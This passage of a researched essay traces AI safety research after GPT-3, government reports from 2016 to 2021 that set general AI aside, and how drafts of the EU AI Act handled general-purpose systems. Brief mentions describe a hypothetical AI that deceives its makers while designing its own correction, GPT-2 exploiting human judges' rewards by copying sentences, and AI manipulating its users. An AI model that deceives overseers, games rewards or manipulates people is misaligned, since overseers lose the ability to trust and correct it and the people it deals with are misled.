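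Even research on concrete failures can miss present harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looked for anything the original framework did not adequately address. That framework sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it hardly covers whether anyone should have used the system at all.

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether discussion of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. They found that reading about existential risk did not make participants, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, less concerned about those harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show whether discussion of existential risk leads funders or governments to spend less on addressing present harms.

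### After GPT-3

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers could study a system that attempted many kinds of tasks and failed in observable ways. Christiano was already working on language models and, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center.

The team mainly used the 2017 method of training models with human feedback. OpenAI researchers had already applied it to GPT-2 in 2019, when the model learned to summarise mostly by copying whole sentences, which the human judges tended to reward. By 2022 alignment research had become a way to make a commercial product more useful. That year OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

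Agendas also became broader. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares "Concrete Problems" with a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and others, who named robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety covers the setting in which people use a system, including cyberattacks that AI makes more dangerous. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment proposals was limited to projects that worked with deep learning.

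In August 2022 OpenAI said it wanted to build AI that could do alignment research itself. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that people could not safely delegate some of this work, because a machine with a reason to deceive its makers could not be trusted to design its own correction. OpenAI argued that a fairly narrow system might be enough, and that people would find it easier to evaluate alignment research than to produce it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can spot a subtle flaw in research they could not have done themselves.

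MIRI became much more pessimistic. In December 2020 it announced that research it had begun in 2017 had made little progress and that its leaders were looking for better directions. In November 2021 it offered more than $1 million in prizes for adventure stories annotated with the narrator's reasoning. It hoped to use them to train language models to write out their reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that he did not expect humanity to solve alignment in time, and that people should aim to "die with dignity" by slightly improving the odds. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but he restated this view at length that June. He argued that the first attempt to align a dangerously capable system had to succeed because a failure would kill everyone.

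### How much of this did timelines cause?

The clearest evidence that timelines mattered comes from funding. Karnofsky said his estimate raised the priority of AI risk, and his foundation cited the possibility of early transformative AI when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Christiano also argued for studying known methods because that work would be valuable if timelines were short. They gave these reasons when they made their choices, so the reasons are less subject to hindsight than later recollections would be.

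Other changes had different causes. In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year, although its advisers had thought MIRI's theory least likely to help if timelines were short. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase mainly to a very positive review by a respected machine-learning researcher. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI's approach, since it had made other grants by then. When MIRI changed direction in 2020, it cited slow progress rather than a new forecast.

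GPT-3 cannot explain why researchers began training systems on human preferences, because they were already doing so three years before its release. Most of the grants in the table came before Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast based on computing power, so the forecast cannot explain those either. By 2015, safety researchers could experiment on deep reinforcement learning systems, and later they could use language models, which were more general. They had good reason to use both even if they had no opinion about timelines.

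Researchers' beliefs about timelines and their choice of research may also have had a common cause. People who work on deep learning tend to know its recent successes well, which may lead them to expect more from it, and are also best equipped to study its failures. Karnofsky's advisers fit this description, so their short timelines and their preference for practical experiments may both have come from their daily work.

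Yudkowsky combined fairly short timelines with a theoretical agenda. He disliked naming dates, but admitted in 2021 that his behaviour implied even odds of general AI well before 2050. Christiano also took early arrival seriously but favoured very different research. They disagreed about whether anyone could align a system built from known methods without first understanding intelligence much better, and a more accurate forecast would not have settled that disagreement.

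## Government reports that set general AI aside, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and partly for that reason his foundation went on to give tens of millions of dollars to AI safety. That October the White House called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years and concluded that it should have little effect on policy. Many people would call a 10 percent chance "very unlikely", so the two may have roughly agreed on timing but disagreed about how much a small or distant chance should affect decisions. Over the next five years most official bodies that wrote about AI reached the same conclusion as the White House, usually with less argument.

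### "At least decades"

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the fullest argument for setting general AI aside. It was published by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. While the Council's subcommittee on AI was preparing the report, the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 written responses to a request for information.

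The Council used "Narrow AI" for work on specific applications, such as strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It described general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Council saw "a broad chasm" between the two. It explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a set of separate problems that each seemed to need their own methods, so nobody had managed to generalize a solution. This description was fair in 2016, but GPT-3 had made it out of date by 2020.

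The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, two of President Obama's senior advisers on science and technology wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to have broad, human-level intelligence in the next 20 years. The White House used the same 20-year horizon in a December follow-up on automation and jobs.

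The Council did not name the experts. Its footnote to the sentence gives a range of opinion from 2030 to "centuries from now". That range starts only 14 years after the report, so it is hard to describe as a consensus on "at least decades". The rest of the footnote is about past overconfidence. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty.

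Some of the written responses supported the Council. In a selection published by MIRI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that machines with broad, superhuman intelligence were decades away "and might never be realized". But the association is a scientific society, not part of the private sector, and some people in companies trying to build general AI expected it much sooner. Shane Legg of DeepMind had given even odds that it would arrive by 2028.

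Later in its report, in a passage on forecasting, the Council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey. It reported that half the respondents gave general AI at least even odds of arriving by 2040, and called such predictions "highly uncertain". It did not compare them with its own estimate, which they contradict. The survey's median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2040 for a 50 percent chance, which implies a chance of about 40 percent by 2036 if the probability rises steadily between those dates. That figure may be too high, because Müller and Bostrom used a fairly easy definition and drew many respondents from general AI conferences. But the same rough calculation gives a little over 20 percent by 2036 for the survey that Grace and colleagues conducted in 2016 and published in 2017.

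The Council also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead "rarely better than coin-flips". That finding is an equally good reason to distrust a forecast of 2040 and a forecast of "at least decades".

### From a distant date to little effect

The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument has three steps:

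1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. For the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about general AI are justified.
3. Those fears should therefore have little effect on policy now.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that a distant date is enough to justify waiting. If that is true, an official can ignore the fears for now without deciding whether they are right. Stuart Russell argued against waiting on the grounds that some preparations may take decades.

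The Council's one reason for the second step was that tackling present security, privacy and safety risks is the best way to build the capacity to deal with more extreme ones. This is plausible for some technical work. For example, a method that keeps a cleaning robot from breaking vases might also help control a more capable machine.

Other proposals are harder to reconcile with the Council's claim. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote in his response that public funding could help researchers make an early start on systems that learn their users' values, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that building something to see what happens was a useful habit in machine learning but the wrong way to approach superintelligent machines, and that work on a theory of such machines should begin now. A government that considered the fears groundless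 would have much less reason to fund that work. The Council left some room for these ideas with the word "almost", and it recommended research on "longer-term capabilities". But it did not compare the possible policies to show that they were the same whether or not the fears were justified.

The argument also depends on the government being able to change course later. Obama stated this assumption in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quotes in part. He suggested watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three decades or five, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Like Oren Etzioni's later argument about canaries in a coal mine, Obama's argument works only if the warning is visible and leaves enough time to act.

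### What the Council wanted to watch

The Council took the need for warning seriously. It had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and their answers fell into three groups:

- *Broader tasks*: a single system copes with a wider range of loosely defined work. An example would be a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- *Fewer methods*: one method handles work that used to require several.
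- *Solutions to particular technical problems*, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much faster.

The Council recommended that its subcommittee monitor such milestones, update the list and report regularly to senior officials. It wanted the government to follow progress in other countries, and it wanted companies to warn officials when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. It pointed out that monitoring would become harder if competition made the companies more secretive.

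Two further recommendations bear on general AI. The first was to prioritize basic and long-term research, which companies tend to neglect. The government was already spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research, and the NITRD Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, an interagency group, wrote a companion plan for that research. The second was for AI and safety professionals to develop a mature field of AI safety engineering. The Council illustrated the need by quoting the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

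Two of the three kinds of milestone on the Council's list of warning signs soon saw progress. GPT-1 clearly demonstrated transfer learning in 2018, and by 2020 GPT-3 was doing with one method what had previously taken many. Household robots made no comparable progress. The researchers had offered the milestones as different guesses about the path to general AI, so progress on two of them did not prove that it was close. But these were the developments that the Council had wanted officials to notice.

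In November 2019, nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still told members of Congress that experts "generally agree" general AI was "many decades" away. "Many decades" is a reasonable summary of the middle forecast in surveys from that period, which was a 50% chance of general AI by around 2060. But "generally agree" overstates the consensus, because individual answers differed enormously.

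### Replies to the White House

MIRI, whose researchers were among those most worried about general AI, called the White House report "very promising". It welcomed the report's acknowledgement of the debate about AI risk and its recommendation to invest in longer-term research. It quoted the passage about "little impact on current policy" in full and did not dispute it. MIRI had been working on a problem that governments ignored, so official support for research and monitoring may have mattered more to it than the Council's view of when general AI would arrive.

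Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was much more critical. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to the Council's statement that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He also suspected officials of playing down AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but offered no evidence.

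His stronger point was that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. The Council wanted transparency only when state and local governments used federal grants to buy AI systems that make important decisions about people. Hibbard expected the objection that openness would help people build dangerous AI, and replied that governments should search for and analyse powerful AI systems as they do nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Someone who expected AI to matter about as much as mobile phones would see no need for such a programme. Support for this policy therefore depends on how seriously one takes the fears, contrary to the Council's second step.

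His disagreement with the Council was also partly about narrower systems, so his case did not depend on a date for general AI. He worried about machines that people would talk to constantly and that could manipulate them, which could happen well before any machine matched people at everything.

HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* accepted the Council's logic but disputed its assumption that the concerns were long-term. This reply is weaker than Hibbard's, because an earlier date would undermine the Council's conclusion only if it also changed what the government should do now.

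### The Pentagon's advisers

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, completed *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* for the Defense Department. JASON described AGI as a small research area that tries to build machines able to do any task a human might do, and considered its public visibility out of proportion to its size and success. It advised the department to keep its spending on AGI "modest", because the area was not advancing rapidly, and to put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs better. The study called AI that could act like a human "at most a small part" of what mattered to the department's mission, as quoted in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

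JASON also associated AGI with a machine's ability to set its own goals. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), it argued that "autonomy" could mean either freedom of will or the ability to follow complicated rules without help. It said existing weapons had some of the latter ability but were "not even a small step" towards freedom of will. This distinction is useful for writing rules about autonomous weapons, but it makes AGI look more remote than the surveys' definitions do, because a machine could do every human job without choosing its own goals.

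The finding that AGI was not advancing also depends on what people count as AGI. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON's remark that AI's successes keep moving the line between present systems and "hoped-for AGI". If people reclassify each success as ordinary AI, AGI will seem to make no progress however much machines improve. JASON also advised the department to track the most rapidly advancing areas of AI, which would have been a sensible way to catch a surprise from deep learning. Officials who looked for progress only in work labelled AGI would have missed such a surprise.

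### Britain, France and the European Union

*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, stated that it used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it said otherwise. It defined general AI as a machine with all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and gave no date for its arrival. The report focused on narrow systems because they were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives and because there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. The committee had received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses, but the only source it cited for the lack of progress was a submission from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

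The committee concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It opposed AI-specific regulation for the time being and thought existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sector. This arrangement suits narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays, which a health regulator can assess. A program that also drafts contracts and teaches algebra would not fall within any one regulator's sector.

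In France, a government mission on AI led by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani published a short explainer, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). It describes "strong AI" as able to match or outperform people in all fields, and calls it "highly unlikely anytime soon". As evidence, the mission invited doubtful readers to have a short conversation with the most advanced chatbot. This was persuasive in March 2018, but anyone who relied on it would have had to reconsider when ChatGPT appeared less than five years later. Either way, a chatbot's conversation is weak evidence about general AI because it covers only part of what people can do. The mission noted that people were already pressing policymakers to consider AI's possible effects, especially on jobs, and that regulators were not used to such speculative subjects.

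*A Definition of AI* (2018), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, described general AI as able to perform "most activities that humans can do" and classed all AI systems then in use as narrow. It listed common sense reasoning, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose as unsolved problems, and gave no date for general AI. The group wrote the definition for use in its own ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, and revised it in 2019.

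The group's main definition covers human-designed systems that choose actions to achieve a complex goal they are given. It does not mention the number of tasks, so a system that could do thousands would count as AI as long as someone else set its goals. But a machine that defined its own purpose, as the group thought general AI must, might fall outside the definition.

| Source | What general AI would do | How far off | Consequence |
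|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Match people across the full range of cognitive tasks | "At least decades" | Little effect on policy, but monitor milestones |
| JASON, 2017 | Any task a human might do | No date; not advancing rapidly | Modest research spending |
| Villani mission, 2018 | Match or outperform people in all fields | "Very far" | Mentioned, with no proposal |
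| House of Lords Select Committee, 2018 | Everything the human intellect can do | No date; "little to no progress" | Outside the report's normal scope |
| High-Level Expert Group, 2018 | Most human activities | No date; several unsolved problems | Mentioned, with no proposal |

The White House's Council was the only one of the four civilian bodies in the table to ask officials to watch for general AI, and the only one to cite a survey of experts on when it might arrive. The French explainer and the European definition contain no evidence about timing other than the chatbot and the list of unsolved problems.

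### Systems that were neither narrow nor general

These documents mostly sort AI into narrow and general systems, and GPT-3 fitted neither description. It could attempt a wide range of tasks, but it was much worse than people at many of them.

A committee that limited itself to narrow AI therefore excluded more than it intended. It wanted to set aside machines that might be decades away, and its wording also left no clear place for broad but unreliable systems, which arrived within two to four years. The problem came from treating breadth and human-level performance as one thing, so it could have arisen even if the committee was right about the date of general AI. The same problem returned when the European Union drafted its AI Act.

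### Two reports from 2021, and China

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had to advise the President and Congress on AI, machine learning and "associated technologies", and its mandate did not distinguish narrow from general AI. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) is organised largely around the government's work. The first eight chapters cover subjects such as warfare, intelligence, recruitment and confidence in AI systems, and none is devoted to general AI.

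In September 2021, three years after the Lords committee had left the subject out, the UK government addressed general AI in its ten-year *National AI Strategy*. In a section on the longer term, it wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It assigned its Office for AI to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise, and it promised to monitor progress more precisely and quickly. Like the White House in 2016, it proposed to watch general AI without regulating it. But the White House had treated superintelligence as a speculative worry that should not drive policy, while the British government named misaligned general AI as a risk it had a duty to assess.

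The evidence that China's government treated general AI differently is weak. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from an American think tank on technology competition, contrasts Xi Jinping's statements on the need to lead the world in AI by 2030 with the lack of any named national AGI programme in the United States. But a country can aim to lead in AI without aiming to build general AI, and a 2025 American memo cannot show how Chinese officials defined their aims in 2017. The memo also suggests that the American position was less clear-cut than the reports imply. A $2 billion programme from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for work on common sense and reasoning in context, which SCSP regards as crucial steps towards AGI.

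By 2025 officials were hearing about general AI as a near-term problem. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced within a few years a model equivalent to a million top programmers. Camrose (2026), in *AI Systems*, told the House of Lords that AGI had been "more a theoretical thought experiment than a serious possibility" when he first studied AI in 1999, and that the technology was moving faster than anyone had expected. The, latter claim is too strong, since Legg and Ray Kurzweil had both predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

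Camrose also asked for a shared definition of AGI. Later that month, in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Tarassenko (2026) recommended Google DeepMind's five-level scale. The lowest level is AI about as capable as an unskilled person, so a system can count as general without being very good.

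## General-purpose systems in the drafting of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, so a system that people could use for almost anything had no obvious place in it. Member states, companies and campaigners argued for more than two years over how the Act should cover such systems.

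Both the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, and the European Parliament had to agree to the Act. Each first adopts its own version of a proposal. Before 2023, the Council did most of the drafting on general-purpose systems. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic chaired it in turn during this work, for six months each.

### From intended purpose to duties

The Commission's proposal placed most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. As Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, point out, it relied heavily on the system's "intended purpose". It assigned duties in three steps:

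1. The provider states what the system is for, in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.
2. That purpose determines the risk class. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, including some safety-critical products and a list of uses in eight areas, among them education and employment.
3. The class determines the duties. High-risk systems had many. Chatbots had only to make clear that they were machines, and spam filters had no duties at all, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*.

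A program that screens job applicants and a general language model come out very differently:

| | Hiring filter | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Rank job applicants | Continue any text |
| Place on the high-risk list | Employment | None |
| Risk class | High | Minimal, or limited if it chats with people |
| Main duties | Manage risks, check training data, document the system, allow human oversight, test accuracy and security | None, or telling people that they are dealing with a machine |

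OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-3 service, quoted in Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, described a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface. Nothing on the high-risk list matches that description, so the language model does not meet the second step of the high-risk test.

The law still applied to language models used for hiring. If a small recruitment firm wrote instructions that made GPT-3 rank applicants, and sold the result as its own product, it would be the provider of a high-risk system because it had stated a high-risk purpose. The firm would have every duty in the hiring filter's column, including checking the training data, which it had never seen and could not change. OpenAI, which chose the data, would have no duties for the hiring tool.

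Sorting systems by use allows different rules for different uses of the same program. An image-recognition program can organise holiday photographs or pick out faces in a crowd, and only the second use calls for strict rules. The approach also meant the Commission did not have to predict how capable AI would become.

### Warnings in August 2021

The Commission's consultation closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses, according to JD Supra. One response, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), came from researchers in Cambridge and Valencia. They named GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as examples of increasingly general systems that other companies would adapt. They wrote that if a company adapted a language model to make decisions in a court or a hospital, it was unclear whether that company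 or the model's developer had to meet the Act's requirements. They urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market.

They also noticed, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, that the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within the eight areas already listed. A digital assistant that gave people medical, legal or financial advice did not appear to be covered.

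The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2015 open letter on AI research, raised a related problem in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (4 August 2021). Its example, according to a literature note on the paper (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*), was that GPT-3 often wrote sentences linking Muslims with violence. The institute wanted providers to assess the risks of all of a system's intended uses. This would help with a system that had several stated purposes, but less with one that had none.

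### Slovenia exempts the developers

In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency sided with developers on the question of who owed the duties. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added a clause to the definition of intended purpose stating that general-purpose AI systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Without an intended purpose, a system could not be high-risk. A new Article 52a stated that selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself bring the system under the Act.

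Under the draft, anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose under their own name, or built one into a regulated product, became the provider, even if they did not modify the system. A recruitment firm that did either would therefore still have all of a provider's duties. The draft's introductory recitals said that developers should cooperate with such firms "as appropriate", but recitals explain a law and do not create duties.

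Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the draft as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. That was true of a system on its own, but not of a hiring tool built from one. Lilian Edwards, a law professor writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to how the draft divided responsibility. In a passage that Open Future quotes, she argued that a company adapting a system almost certainly could not demand the training data or force the developer to change anything. The large suppliers, who could do both, had no liability.

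### France reverses the direction

On 13 May 2022 the French presidency circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), that deleted Article 52a. The draft would have required developers whose general-purpose system "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to manage risks, check their data, document the system, inform users about it, and test its accuracy and security. They would also have had to assess their own compliance and keep the documents for ten years.

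The French draft required developers to read "possible use" wherever these requirements mentioned a system's intended purpose. The Slovenian draft had exempted a language model with no stated purpose from all duties, but now its developer had to consider hiring, education and every other high-risk use that somebody might make of it.

France left out two of the usual high-risk requirements, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. This was sensible because both depend on how a particular customer sets up the system. For example, a language model's developer cannot decide who reviews a rejected job application at a recruitment firm that uses the model.

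Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from the duties. Larger developers could avoid them by explicitly ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith. The exclusion did not count if a developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", and a developer who learned of widespread misuse had to act against it. A company could therefore avoid the duties by forbidding the use of its system in hiring, unless a regulator could show that the company had good reason to expect customers to ignore the ban.

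### What the Council left for later

The Czech presidency, which began in July 2022, at first kept the French approach. In September it changed the main article so that the Commission would decide later how the requirements applied to general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU (2022) described this draft as tailoring the requirements. The Commission would make the decision in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it adopts under the supervision of the member states.

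The Council of the EU adopted its position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 6 December 2022. It has a separate part, Title IA, on general-purpose systems. Title IA refers to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including the two that France had left out, but none of them would apply until the Commission had adapted them. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this, and would have to consider what was technically feasible and how developers and their customers divided the work.

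The Council's December text also closed a possible loophole by exempting developers only if they excluded "all" high-risk uses. The French wording had said "any", which might have been read as meaning at least one.

For the recruitment firm and its supplier, the four texts worked out like this:

| Text | Developer of the language model | Firm that sells the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |
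| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Explicitly exempt | All high-risk duties |
| French draft, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, unless it is small or rules out high-risk uses | All high-risk duties |
| Council position, December 2022 | Requirements for the Commission to specify, unless it rules out all high-risk uses | All high-risk duties |

The member states had agreed that developers should have duties but had put off deciding what those duties would be. Bitkom (2022), a German digital-industry association, objected that such a central question belonged in the legislation itself. The objection was fair, since companies could not work out the cost of complying with rules that had not been written. The Council defended the delay on the grounds that the Commission would first consult and study the likely effects, and that the member states would keep the final say.

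### A definition that fitted reusable parts

The Slovenian draft described general-purpose AI systems as "able to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples were image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. The French and Czech drafts kept the list and added that such a system may work in many contexts and form part of many other AI systems.

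A speech recogniser is narrow AI in the usual sense, but it counted as a general-purpose system in these drafts because many industries need to turn sound into text. GPT-3 also qualified, because it could answer questions and translate. Under this definition, a system was general-purpose if people could reuse it widely, regardless of how many different tasks it could do, how well it did them or whether it could learn new ones.

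*A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, gave speech recognition software as its example of a general-purpose system. Mozilla (2022) pointed out that public discussion centred on models such as GPT-3, but that the draft Act's definition would also cover the ordinary object-detection services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold to other businesses.

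This definition was reasonable for dividing up duties. A speech recogniser raises the same difficulty as GPT-3 when a customer builds it into a high-risk product, because the customer chooses the use and somebody else chose the training data. The definition was much less suitable for identifying the systems with the widest abilities. It was also far from what the Commission's own expert group had meant by general AI in 2018, which was a system that could do most of what people do.

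The Slovenian draft covered systems "able to" perform these functions, while the later drafts covered systems that the provider intended to perform them. This change in wording went almost unnoticed. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed out that GPT-3 had learned to write simple programs, an ability its developers had not planned. The institute's proposed definition kept "able to" and added that the system could have several purposes, whether or not its developers intended them.

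To illustrate its definition, the institute explained that a program that only detects skin cancer or only finds potholes has one purpose, a program that does both has two, and general-purpose systems may have many more. This comes closer to counting tasks, but the institute did not apply it consistently. Its list of influential general-purpose systems included GPT-3 and also AlphaStar, which played only StarCraft II.

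### Who should carry the duties

Nearly everyone agreed that a company using a general-purpose system for hiring or medicine should have duties. They disagreed about whether the original developer should have duties too.

Ten European software associations wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act. In a letter that Open Future quotes, they called its inclusion a "fundamental departure from its original objective". BusinessEurope (2022), which represents employers, also objected that including general-purpose AI did not fit a law based on the risks of particular uses. Including it was a departure, but keeping to the original design was not obviously better, because that design gave small firms duties that only their suppliers could fulfil.

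In an informal paper on the Czech draft, the US government made the more practical argument that developers often have "limited visibility" of how customers will use their systems, so some could not manage the risks of every use. This is a strong objection to the French idea of assessing all possible uses, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to document training data or test for known biases, which they can do without knowing who their customers are.

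The Future of Life Institute argued in its May 2022 paper that developers were best placed to assess their systems. One model could be the basis of several hundred products, so a single flaw, such as GPT-3's bias against Muslims, could spread to all of them. Assessing the model once would also save the companies behind those products from each trying to do it themselves. The institute wanted outside assessors to assess a system before it went on sale, while the French draft let developers assess their own systems.

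Both sides claimed to be protecting innovation. The institute cited ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, which feared that small companies would lose access to the best models if they alone were responsible for making those models comply. The software associations feared that rules for developers would discourage people from releasing open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Both fears could be justified, since duties on developers would help a start-up that builds on a large company's model but hurt one that gives away its own.

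Open-source models were the hardest case, because the French and Czech drafts explicitly covered them. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that this would harm volunteers whose models offered an alternative to large technology companies' models. He and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies later proposed exempting open-source releases and giving other developers a voluntary code of conduct. People who used an open-source model in a regulated product would still have had to comply. Mozilla suggested a narrower exemption for non-commercial releases that came with the information other companies needed to comply.

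In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute and other civil society groups published an open letter calling for developers and users to share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities" (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). This principle addresses the US objection better than identical duties for everyone, because developers would be responsible for the data and the model, and their customers for the use.

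The institute is best known for its concern about humanity's survival, but its 2022 paper relied mostly on arguments about bias, unsafe products and costs to small companies. Readers could accept those arguments without expecting general AI soon, or at all.

### Whether ChatGPT took the legislators by surprise

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems "surprised" EU legislators. Some critics say it showed that the AI Act was out of date before it passed.

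The Council's drafts included duties for developers of general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT had no part in the decision to impose them. Member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed the text on 18 November, 12 days before the release, and sent it to the ministers without changes. Open Future reports that the provisions on general-purpose systems had been the same since September. The Council's press release on the vote, *Council of EU* (2022), describes the same arrangement.

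ChatGPT's popularity probably surprised the Act's drafters. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Open Future, which followed the drafts closely, calls the earlier discussion of general-purpose AI "relatively marginal". Parliament had also been slower than the Council to address the subject. The April 2022 draft report from Parliament's two lead committees contained no amendments on it, although the legal affairs committee later proposed limited duties. In June 2023 Parliament adopted separate rules for foundation models, a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021.

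Risto Uuk defends the legislators in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). He argues that people had spotted the gap by August 2021 and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, was the contact for its May 2022 paper and helped shape the final rules, so he has an interest in showing that the early warnings were good and that legislators acted on them.

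The documents of the time support his main point, and the response from Cambridge and Valencia is good evidence for it because it came from outside his organisation. He is too generous about some of the details. He credits Slovenia with the idea that general-purpose AI might need "its own treatment", but Slovenia proposed an exemption. He also says that the Council agreed on "certain obligations" in 2022, but doesn't mention that it had left the Commission to define them.

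ChatGPT exposed a weakness in the drafts, which mostly treated a general-purpose system as a component that one company supplies to another. The developer's main task was to help that second company comply. But millions of people used ChatGPT directly, for purposes that no company in between had chosen. The final law's definition of a general-purpose system mentions "direct use" as well as integration into other systems.

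If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, the Council would probably still have asked for some duties on developers. Parliament seems less likely to have added its rules for foundation models, since its lead committees had proposed no such rules in 2022.

### The law as it stands

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. As Gstrein and colleagues explain, the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, which would probably exclude a speech recogniser. According to Uuk, all developers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers have fewer duties. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them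 from attack. The Act automatically includes a model in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about thirty times as many as GPT-3's. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Lawmakers have delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring filters, so developers of general-purpose models have to comply first.
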